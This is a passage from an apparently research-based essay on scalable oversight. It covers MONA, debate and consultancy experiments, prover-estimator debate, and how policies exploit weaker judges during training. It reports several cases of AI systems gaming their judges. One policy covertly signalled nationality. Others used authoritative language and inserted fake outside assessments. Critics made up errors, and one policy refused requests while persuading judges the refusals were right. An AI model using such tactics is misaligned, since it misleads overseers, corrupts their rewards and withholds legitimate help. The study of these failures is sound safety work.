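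The drawback is that the policy also fails to learn good strategies that the overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues mention Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. A policy trained with MONA would probably not have found it. The researchers considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and intended it for much more capable ones. But the drawback is likely to be greatest when the judge is far behind the policy, because more of the policy's best ideas will then look pointless or wrong.

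MONA doesn't improve the judge's forecasts either. It also does nothing about reward hacking within a single step, such as a chatbot exaggerating in one answer, which is the problem hindsight simulation addresses.

Farquhar and colleagues warn that the simulated outcomes in hindsight simulation can bring back multi-step hacking. In a version of the loan task, they based approval on the decision a frozen copy of a model made after reading the rewritten application. The policy again learned to signal nationality, because the frozen model responded to the application's tone. Using a stronger predictor carries a similar risk. For example, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward without mentioning that it was undeserved.

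They therefore prefer approval based on the overseer's own predictions, with other methods to catch single-step hacking. This makes sense for an agent that takes many steps and can influence how a judge evaluates the later ones. Hindsight is more useful for a single piece of advice whose result an independent source can establish, because it corrects an expectation that the policy itself may have created.

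### Effects that no judge could foresee

Some consequences are impossible to foresee, however capable the judge. *The Cluelessness Objection* gives the example of a doctor who saved a pregnant woman's life centuries ago, not knowing that Hitler would be one of her descendants. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman used such cases against consequentialism, the view that whether an action is right depends on its consequences. He argued that it can't guide us because we don't know most of the consequences of anything we do.

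Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, agrees that the ignorance is deep. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which can affect which children they conceive, and then everything those children do. These effects don't fade, because the number of people affected grows with each generation. We can't expect them to cancel out either. If 10,000 later effects are each equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, their sum will on average be about 80 units from zero, far more than a one-unit benefit to the old lady. So nobody can be much more than 50% confident that helping her will make the world's history better.

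Greaves argues that this doesn't matter for *expected* value. Helping the old lady might lead to the birth of a dictator, but not helping her is equally likely to. These possibilities cancel out in expectation, so the foreseeable benefit determines which act has the higher expected value.

This reply relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. Lenman rejects the principle because it can contradict itself. If we know nothing about a book's colour, the principle gives "red" a probability of one half when the options are "red" and "not red", but one tenth when the options are ten different colours. Greaves answers that this shows only that the principle needs restrictions. Medical statistics relies on a similar principle, and in the case of the old lady, every story about the effects of helping has an equally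 plausible counterpart about not helping.

Greaves thinks other cases, such as giving out bednets, pose a real problem. Bednets prevent children from dying of malaria, but they also affect the size of the population. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad, with no agreed way to weigh them. These possibilities aren't symmetric, so indifference doesn't apply. Greaves tentatively suggests that a reasonable person might hold a range of probabilities instead of a single one. If some of them favour giving and others don't, there may be no definite answer about which choice is permissible. Greaves also points out that choosing a career or raising taxes has the same structure, and most people make such decisions without much distress.

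Other philosophers disagree about how serious the problem is. *Clues for Consequentialists* argues on statistical grounds that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, so we can follow strategies based on them. Dorsey's *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness* (2012) argues that the objection should trouble consequentialists no more than general scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in an external world. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply that shares its title with Lenman's paper, adds that distant consequences could matter even if we could not track them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between the two kinds of case fails and that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

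If Greaves is right about the old lady, unpredictable effects of that kind give a judge no reason to block an action, since blocking it would have unpredictable effects too. They also give a more capable policy no advantage over its judge. Cases like the bednets are harder because a policy may have worked out long-run arguments that its judge can't assess, and there may never be a measurement that shows whether the policy or the judge was right.

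## Helping a weaker judge with critics and debate

Many of a judge's mistakes come from missing something that another model could have pointed out. A judge that wouldn't check the hospital's infusion pumps on its own can do so once a critic mentions them. But a critic that notices more than the judge may also be able to mislead it.

### Two models and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two models criticize each other. Both see a question, give their answers and take turns making statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model wins. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, each model does best by being honest and as convincing as possible, because its opponent can expose a false answer.

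Debate could also settle arguments that are too long for the judge to read. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten claims, each of those depends on ten more, and so on for six levels, which makes a million claims at the bottom. The debaters can pick one disputed claim at each level, so the judge only has to check a single small claim at the end.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review. A critic claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The model that wrote the code traces the function to show that it doesn't. The critic disputes one step, a call to a software library, and the coding model cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the live system runs a different version of the library from the one documented. The judge then only has to check which version the live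 system runs.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge may question the model. In the original form, the experimenters assign the consultant a wrong answer half the time. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many errors by judges of human consultants arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it chose. Open consultancy is a fairer comparison with debate and is closer to how a policy would normally present its work.

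### When the debaters can see more than the judge

Some early experiments used questions about long passages. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) let the debaters read the passage but hid it from the judge. Debates between strong models helped weaker judges find the right answer, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. In consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate.

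Debate helped less when the judge could also read the passage. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, think this suggests that some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than checking it better. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on mathematics, coding and logic tasks in which the judge could see everything. Its advantage over consultancy was smaller there, and it didn't consistently beat a judge that answered the question directly.

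A debater that quotes a passage the judge can't see supplies missing evidence, as a complete log of an agent's work would. If the judge already has all the evidence, debate can help only by improving the judge's reasoning.

### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues tested this harder case with five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model played both proposer and critic, and the weaker one was the judge. The proposer wrote a solution, and the critic decided whether to agree with it, so neither had to defend a position it rejected. After two rounds of speeches, the judge ruled the solution correct or incorrect. They compared this setup with open consultancy.

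The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning in which an answer must match a hidden grid exactly. The researchers measured the judge's verdicts with macro-F1, which prevents a judge from scoring well by accepting everything. For correct solutions,

F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

where a is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, b the number of wrong ones it accepts, and c the number of correct ones it rejects. A second F1 measures in the same way how well the judge identifies wrong solutions, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

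| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in macro-F1 from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
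| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |

Debate clearly helped three of the five pairs, and the changes in the other two were too small to distinguish from chance. The first gain came partly from the judge's instructions, since a simpler prompt improved the judge under consultancy and cut the gain from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

In the three successful pairs, debate lowered the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points and barely changed the share of correct ones it rejected. This is useful for training, where accepting a wrong solution rewards bad work.

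The gap in solving ability between judge and debater doesn't explain which pairs benefited from debate. The larger Qwen judge trailed its debater by 8.5 points and gained from debate, while the gpt-oss judge trailed by 8.7 and didn't. All the debaters were better at checking solutions than at writing them, even in the pairs where debate failed, so this doesn't explain the difference either.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and that the judge must check the critic's claims instead of repeating them. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic was no better at this than the judge working alone. Those judges also did less checking with a critic. The gpt-oss judge worked through the problem itself in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy and in 31% under debate. In the successful pairs, the judges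 did so in at least 91% of their correct verdicts under debate.

The evidence for the checking requirement is weaker. The two pairs that didn't meet it also lacked a critic better than the judge, and a judge has little to gain from a critic no better than itself, however carefully it checks. A convincing test would pair a strong critic with a judge that doesn't check. The researchers also caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

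Rebuttals had no measurable benefit. In the successful pairs, judges that saw only the solution and the critic's opening position agreed 94% to 99% of the time with judges that saw the whole debate. Adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't help either, so the benefit on code didn't come simply from more computation.

With a critic, the successful judges came within three points of the critic's macro-F1, so a developer could have done about as well by using the critic's verdicts directly. Using the larger Qwen model as the judge raised macro-F1 under consultancy from 0.692 to 0.805, but left it almost unchanged under debate, at 0.837. The main reason to keep a weaker judge is that the developer may not trust the stronger model. But these critics had no incentive to deceive, so the experiment doesn't show how well a weaker judge would resist a critic that did.

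### When debate makes a judge worse

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about unfamiliar topics in science and technology, with one debater assigned the true answer and the other a false one. People chose an answer, read a debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while the accuracy of a group that heard from a consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

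The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may be due to an unlucky start. Another group, which read debates before a group discussion, rose from 52.0% to 63.0%, but this change was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In a study of claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) also found that debate moved people towards accurate views more than consultancy did.

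Results for language-model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A judge that is usually right before the debate can be persuaded to abandon many correct answers if the false side argues well. That risk is lower when a critic can agree with a correct solution.

Weak judges may do better with a less adversarial format than debate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step. In one pair of models, this format beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger judges. It can also fail when both models share a mistake, because they can agree on it and leave the judge with no dispute to examine.

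### When the people knew something the model didn't

Experiments with people can make oversight look easier than it will be with stronger models. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a chatbot answered difficult questions better than people or the chatbot did alone. This seemed to show that people could question a model and catch its mistakes.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that a simpler strategy probably explains some of the gain. Many participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the chatbot on the rest. On questions of factual knowledge, participants were less likely to be right if their conversation went beyond one exchange.

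Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a person knows the answers to 20, including 10 that the model gets wrong. The person gets 80 right by answering those 20 and copying the model's answers to the rest, without evaluating any of its reasoning. This advantage over the model disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people questions that few of them could answer unaided, on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The participants talked to a chatbot that they knew was usually but not always right. They then answered 71% of the questions correctly, but would have scored 75% by copying the chatbot's initial answers. Reading arguments for both sides before the conversation didn't significantly improve overall accuracy, though it helped when the chatbot's initial answer was wrong.

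In a second study, people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them even when the answers were wrong. Both studies used old models, but the comparison with simple copying is still a good test of any method for helping a judge.

### A weak model as the critic

The weaker model can also criticize without deciding anything. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weak one commented on the answer, and the strong one revised it. The weak model could help even if it couldn't answer the question itself, for example by suggesting that the strong model had overlooked a condition.

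On IFEval, which tests instruction following, comments from a 3.8-billion-parameter model raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 61.6% to 72.1%. On graduate-level science questions, the score rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. On 60 competition mathematics problems, a critic that scored 40.0% by itself helped a model improve from 71.7% to 75.0%, a difference of two problems.

Some of this gain may come from giving the strong model a second attempt, since Jin and colleagues didn't measure how well it did when it revised without comments. They did test deliberately bad feedback by reusing, where available, comments that had led the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one. With 16 attempts per IFEval question, at least one answer was right 88.0% of the time with these comments, 90.8% with ordinary ones and 77.8% with no revision. On the science questions, however, the bad comments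 removed the whole benefit.

A weak critic can therefore improve a cooperative model's work, but a developer still can't rely on it to judge whether the final answer is good, because the strong model can ignore a correct warning. When Jin and colleagues used the critiques for training, they kept only those that led to a correct revision, which requires ground truth.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

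Even a strong, honest critic may know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem when people debated physics questions before human judges, and in *Debate update* they call it the obfuscated arguments problem.

For example, suppose two debaters disagree about whether a number is prime, and the number has 617 digits and is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that it isn't prime without finding its factors. The dishonest debater, who says it is prime, can divide the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 1,000 ranges and claim for each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that exactly one of these claims is false, but identifying it and then narrowing down its range would mean factoring the number, which is beyond any known practical method.

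The honest debater can only guess which claim is false, and will challenge a true one 99.9% of the time. The judge then sees a long argument that survives inspection and an opponent who insists it contains a mistake. A dishonest opponent could insist the same about a correct argument. To have a 95% chance of finding the one false claim, the judge would need to check 950 of the 1,000, which defeats the purpose of debate.

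Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work in practice, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than testing for primes. But they could construct arguments with hidden flaws for every physics question they were studying, and those arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw is either. It can keep adding claims that sound relevant and might be true, until some of the false ones together support its answer.

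Predictions about the hospital could have the same structure. A policy might defend the merger with 1,000 claims, each stating that staff won't confuse a particular pair of drug names. A critic could know from other hospitals that staff will probably confuse at least one pair, without knowing which.

### Putting probabilities on the claims

Prover-estimator debate, proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, removes the need to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, divides the main claim into smaller ones. An estimator, Bob, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. Alice gains if she was right about Bob's probability and loses if she was wrong.

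In the factoring example, Bob can give each of the 1,000 claims a 99.9% chance of being true and still be certain that one is false. He can therefore reject the conclusion without locating the mistake. Suppose Alice picks a claim at random and says that Bob's estimate is too low. If the claim is true, she gains 1 − 0.999 = 0.001, and if it is false, she loses 0.999. Her expected gain is

0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0

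so she gets nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't find herself. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result, that an honest Bob can match a dishonest Alice on average without needing vastly more computing power.

The protocol makes an honest Alice's job harder, because Bob can also cast slight doubt on every step of a correct argument. The guarantee for her therefore requires stability, meaning that if each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing, for some modest number ρ.

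An argument that needs all 1,000 of its claims to be true has a ρ of 1,000, so even a 0.1% doubt about each could overturn it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies support a drug, in a case where two-thirds of them do. Here ρ is 4, because each supporting study would need at least a 25% chance of being wrong before the majority could be certain to disappear. If no stable argument is available, the protocol rejects the claim even when it is true. It might block a safe merger whose defence requires every pair of drug names to be easy to tell apart, but accept one where a barcode check would catch any mix-up.

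Alice must also be able to answer every smaller question correctly, and the person at the end must judge correctly. Each claim can divide into only a few others, because the bound on how much computation Bob needs grows about eightfold with each additional claim. The result is purely theoretical and assumes that training reaches the right equilibrium. Three researchers who later joined the project found and corrected an error in how an earlier version of the main theorem defined stability.

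### Disputes over values

All of these methods need a step that someone can check, and questions about values sometimes contain one. In OpenAI's introduction to debate, two models argue about where someone should go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, so a choice that seemed to be a matter of taste now depends on a delivery date that someone can check.

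Debaters who agree on the facts can still disagree about what is right. In the case of the retired nurse's synthetic voice, they could dispute whether comforting the patients justifies deceiving them. Neither would be lying, so the claim that lies are easier to refute than to defend gives no reason to expect the better answer to win.

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) held debates on 145 moral dilemmas and other contested questions. For each question, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, read debates between different pairs of models, which also swapped sides. On average, about 85% of its verdicts on a question favoured the same side. Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's prior views strongly influenced the result. Some positions may also have been easier to defend, since the questions included fairly clear-cut moral choices.

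When the researchers described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a debater's own position, the debater also often chose to defend the side the judge would prefer. Rewarding debaters for winning could therefore teach them to appeal to a judge's values instead of testing those values.

Debate can still expose inconsistent verdicts. If a judge blocked a hospital merger but approved a similar school merger, a critic could point out the conflict, though the facts alone may not determine which verdict should change.

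## What happens when a policy is trained against a weaker judge

In most of the debate experiments, the judge graded models that had not been trained to score well with it. Training is a much harder test of a judge, because the policy gradually produces more of the kinds of answers that the judge grades incorrectly.

### How training finds a judge's mistakes

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as a sum:

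score = true quality + bias + noise

Random noise in a judge's scores mostly cancels out over many updates, but a bias, such as a preference for long or confident answers, is consistent enough for a policy to learn to exploit. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its score through this bias instead of by improving true quality.

Training against a weaker judge can help a policy at first and harm it later. Suppose that on some hard problems, 10% of a policy's answers are right, 85% are plainly wrong and 5% are wrong but persuasive. The judge accepts 90% of the right answers, 5% of the plainly wrong ones and 95% of the persuasive ones. It looks like a good judge because it accepts 90% of right answers and only 10% of all wrong ones.

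Now suppose each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%. The plainly wrong answers soon become rare, and accuracy climbs from 10% to about 58%. By then nearly all the remaining mistakes are persuasive, and the judge accepts 90% of wrong answers. After that, accuracy falls towards zero because the judge accepts persuasive wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. The judge's overall acceptance rate rises the whole time, so a developer who saw only the rewards would notice nothing wrong. This can happen even if the policy is no more capable than the judge and isn't trying to deceive it.

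Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall before language-model judges were common. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters, trained other reward models on its preferences, and then trained policies against those models. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rises with the square root of the policy's distance from its starting point, then declines. The curves changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so Gao and colleagues could predict how high the gold score would get.

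The flaws a policy exploits depend on the policy as well as the judge. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, 2026) point out that training can reinforce a flawed kind of answer only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They call the product of these two rates exposure. If a policy writes 256 responses per step, a flaw that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A flaw that appears in 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time is rewarded only about 2.3 times. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. That was also the flaw that fooled the judge most often in only six of those runs.

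The flaws the researchers studied were very rare in the original policy, so they had to plant them in its fine-tuning data, and even then the policy exploited them only on hard problems. Their version of GRPO divides each response's difference from the group's average score by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If the judge accepts one response out of eight, that response's normalized score is about 2.5, but if it accepts seven, each gets about 0.35. A wrong answer that the judge accepts therefore has the most influence when the group contains few right answers.

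### The DeepMind experiment

The clearest test of a judge weaker than its policy is the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy on problems resembling those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. It read each problem and the policy's written solution, but not the policy's hidden reasoning, and decided whether the final answer was right. The researchers used the true answers only for measurement, except in a comparison run that used them as the reward.

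The judge was tracked with the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between its verdicts and the truth. It is 1 for a judge that is always right and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

With the judge alone, the reward kept rising, but accuracy reached 72.6% and then fell, while the judge's correlation with the truth declined steadily. The policy learned to use authoritative language and unjustified shortcuts, and to add text presented as someone else's assessment of its solution. Such text appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. Although the judge's parameters didn't change, its written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

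In the debate version, the same model also acted as a critic, writing a short critique before the judge voted. If the solution earned a reward of r, the critic earned 1 − r. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge's correlation with the truth lasted much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the true answers.

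Performance gap recovered (PGR) is usually measured from the weak supervisor's own accuracy, which was 66.7% here. On that basis, the judge alone recovered about 56% of the gap at its peak, and debate recovered about 76%.

Kenton and colleagues consider the stable accuracy more important than the two extra points, because a developer without true answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

Some of that stability may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems. A policy that changes more slowly would take longer to exploit its judge. But slower training doesn't obviously explain the higher peak, and tests of earlier solvers and critics against later ones suggested that both had largely stopped improving about 40% of the way through. The comparison also rests on three runs with the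 judge alone, four with debate and one with true answers. The researchers estimated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

### A weaker judge and a critic that cheats

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. With this judge alone, hacking began sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped further. With the reply, the weakened judge nearly matched the accuracy that the standard judge achieved with a critic. The reply gave no advantage with the standard judge, whose performance was already stable.

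This is encouraging for supervision by weaker models, but the critic facing the weakened judge frequently made up errors and misquoted the solution, and the solver answered with emphatic, accusatory language. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They accept that it may lie, because developers would keep only the solver's first response when they deploy the model. Lying would be a problem for a developer who wanted to use the critic's arguments as evidence about a particular answer.

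The critic can also hack the judge. Without a word limit, it wrote much longer critiques and won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented this, but they leave a critic little room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

Telling the critic to be honest made little difference. One prompt asked it to confirm correct solutions, which it often did early in training but rarely did by the end, because its reward depended on the judge rejecting the solution. When the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers, training overrode that instruction too, and accuracy recovered to about the usual peak. They describe this as a mild test, since a prompt is easier to override than a goal that a model has learned.

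Several simpler remedies failed. When the judge compared two solutions instead of grading one, the policy hacked it faster. Asking for short, numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made the later decline worse. Using a critic that wasn't trained alongside the solver worked no better than using no critic, and sometimes worse.

In another experiment, the researchers froze the solver and trained only the critic, using the true answers. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. But when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were too noisy or too hard to change. A strong model can therefore identify the right verdict and still have trouble getting a weaker judge to accept it.

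A run with only a fifth of the training problems suggests why hacking is easy to learn. When the reward came from true answers, the policy did much better on the problems it trained on than on new ones, but this gap was smaller when the reward came from the judge. What the policy learned about getting high scores from the judge therefore carried over well to new problems. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's errors are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a small number of problems on which the judge is easy to fool could affect the policy's behaviour on all problems.

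They also list several limits. The work covers only mathematics and checks only final answers, so a right answer with faulty reasoning counts as a success. The judge and policy come from the same model family, and a larger capability gap, or one between people and a superhuman system, might cause different failures. They don't know why debate keeps the judge's performance stable or why accuracy levels off below what training on true answers achieves.

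### Whether the gap or the judge sets the pace

Kenton and colleagues hypothesize that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find its flaws unless something is added to prevent it. Developers would still want to know how long a judge will remain adequate. If that depends on how much more capable the judge is than the policy, they will need a better judge each time the policy improves. If it depends more on the judge's own ability, a good judge could serve for several generations of policies.

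The DeepMind experiment can't separate these explanations, because weakening the judge also changed its position relative to the policy. Wang tried to separate them by training two small policies, with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, against eight judges in 12 combinations. The policies trained on grade-school word problems from the GSM8K dataset. The judges had no reference answers and answered only yes or no.

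Wang measured the depth of hacking as the fraction by which training reduced the judge's rate of rejecting wrong answers. One judge accepted 22% of wrong answers at the start and 54% late in training, so the depth was (0.54 − 0.22) / (1 − 0.22) = 0.41. A depth of 1 would mean the judge accepted every wrong answer by that point.

Before running most of the experiments, Wang chose two comparisons to test the explanations against each other. In each, the judge with the larger lead over its policy was the less accurate of the two judges. The lead is again logit(AUC) − logit(accuracy), where AUC measures the judge's skill at grading and accuracy measures the policy's skill at solving.

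| Comparison | Policy | Judge | Judge's lead | Judge's AUC | Steps to a depth of 0.3 | Depth in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 2.40 | 0.844 | 17.4 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.49 | 0.873 | 44.8 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.76 | 0.740 | 14.0 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.99 | 0.808 | 22.5 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the judge with the larger lead failed sooner and more completely than the other, contrary to what we would expect if a larger lead protected a judge. At the depth of 0.5 that Wang had originally planned to use, it failed 3.5 times sooner in the first comparison.

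Judges that were better at telling right from wrong tended to be hacked less deeply. Over all 12 combinations, the correlation between the judge's AUC and the depth of hacking was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between the judge's lead and the depth of hacking was −0.30, with an interval that included zero. But Wang's data can't establish that AUC is the better predictor, because the lead is a transformed AUC minus a constant for each policy, and with only two policies the two measures are hard to tell apart.

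Gao and colleagues had similarly found that a policy with 6 billion parameters overoptimized about as much as one with 1.2 billion. They also tested only two policy sizes, and noted that the result contradicted some of their other findings.

Within each of three model families, Wang's larger judges were fooled less deeply, but size did not reliably predict depth across families. The same policy fooled three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters to depths of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85.

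Wang's study provides very little evidence about judges weaker than their policies. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the judge was at least as large as the policy. The exception paired a 0.6-billion-parameter judge with the larger policy, but the two were about equally capable, solving 58.5% and 61% of the problems respectively. The smaller judge reached a depth of 0.98, but the judge Wang compared it with had already reached 0.97, so a weaker judge had almost no room to do worse. The smaller judge also came from a different family. A capability gap could still matter a great deal once a policy is well ahead of its judge.

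Training against the judges also did little to improve the policies. No combination of policy and judge raised average accuracy on new problems by more than 4 percentage points, about as much as chance could produce. Training the larger policy on true answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge's reward was the problem for that policy. In the worst result, from the smaller policy and a one-billion-parameter judge, accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 62% to 100%. Accuracy in the DeepMind experiment may have risen before it fell because the judge reasoned at length before voting and the policy had more ability for training to bring out.

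Initial strictness doesn't protect a judge either. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained models on GSM8K in a setup that restricted their reasoning, using judgments made without reference answers. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed at about 20%. Before training, the eight-billion-parameter judge accepted 44% of wrong answers, fewer than the two other judges tested. After one round of training, it accepted 93%, more than either of them. Rewarding correct answers instead raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points and left the judge's pass rate almost unchanged.

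### Reasoning judges on tasks without checkable answers

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tested whether judges that reason before scoring hold up better on general requests such as essays and advice. These tasks have no answer key, so the researchers treated a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores, trained policies against these judges, and used gpt-oss-120b to grade the policies' responses.

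Every policy trained against a judge that scored without reasoning eventually hacked it. Most ended up receiving close to the maximum score from their judge while their gold-standard scores fell. Larger judges delayed the hacking and let gold-standard scores peak higher, but didn't prevent it. Giving a judge detailed rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b didn't prevent it either.

Policies trained against reasoning judges kept scoring higher by the gold standard, but the best of them, based on Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse requests and add text that persuaded judges the refusal was right. It did this in all of the more than 100 examples the researchers inspected. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to target this behaviour didn't stop the policy from fooling it.

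The policy also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark, and scored 89.6% on creative writing, between OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2%. An eight-billion-parameter policy had misled judges much stronger than itself. The policies' scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 training steps and then much faster, so a shorter experiment could have missed the problem.

A judge's agreement with the gold standard before training poorly predicted the results of training against it. A reasoning judge with four billion parameters scored 85.9 on a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect, and the policies trained against it earned high gold-standard scores. A non-reasoning judge with 14 billion parameters scored 87.8 but led to ordinary reward hacking. Reasoning helped only when the judge had also learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. This may be because such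 a judge acquires some of the gold standard's blind spots, so a policy that learns to fool the judge also fools the gold standard.

Training against a stronger judge produced real gains in medicine and science. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected the training judge's decision that a policy's responses had newly satisfied a rubric criterion. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rejection rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving to the end.

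The stronger judge couldn't make up for what the rubrics left out. Frontier models preferred the trained policy when they graded with the rubrics but the original model when they graded without them. Training had made the responses more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the criteria rewarded including something, so training did little to discourage false or unnecessary claims.

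Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to estimate, without another judge, when a policy has stopped improving. They gave the policy the rubric and had it write responses, then measured how much less probability it assigned to those responses when the rubric was removed. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such responses without being given the rubric. It was smallest within 100 training steps of the point where the frontier panel's scores peaked. Because the measure depends on the rubric, it can't detect harms that the rubric omits.

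### When the judges are people

People can also be the weaker judges. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models with about seven billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. They hired 35 people to check the answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students with programming experience to check the programs, with ten minutes per program. None of these checkers knew whether an output came from before or after training.

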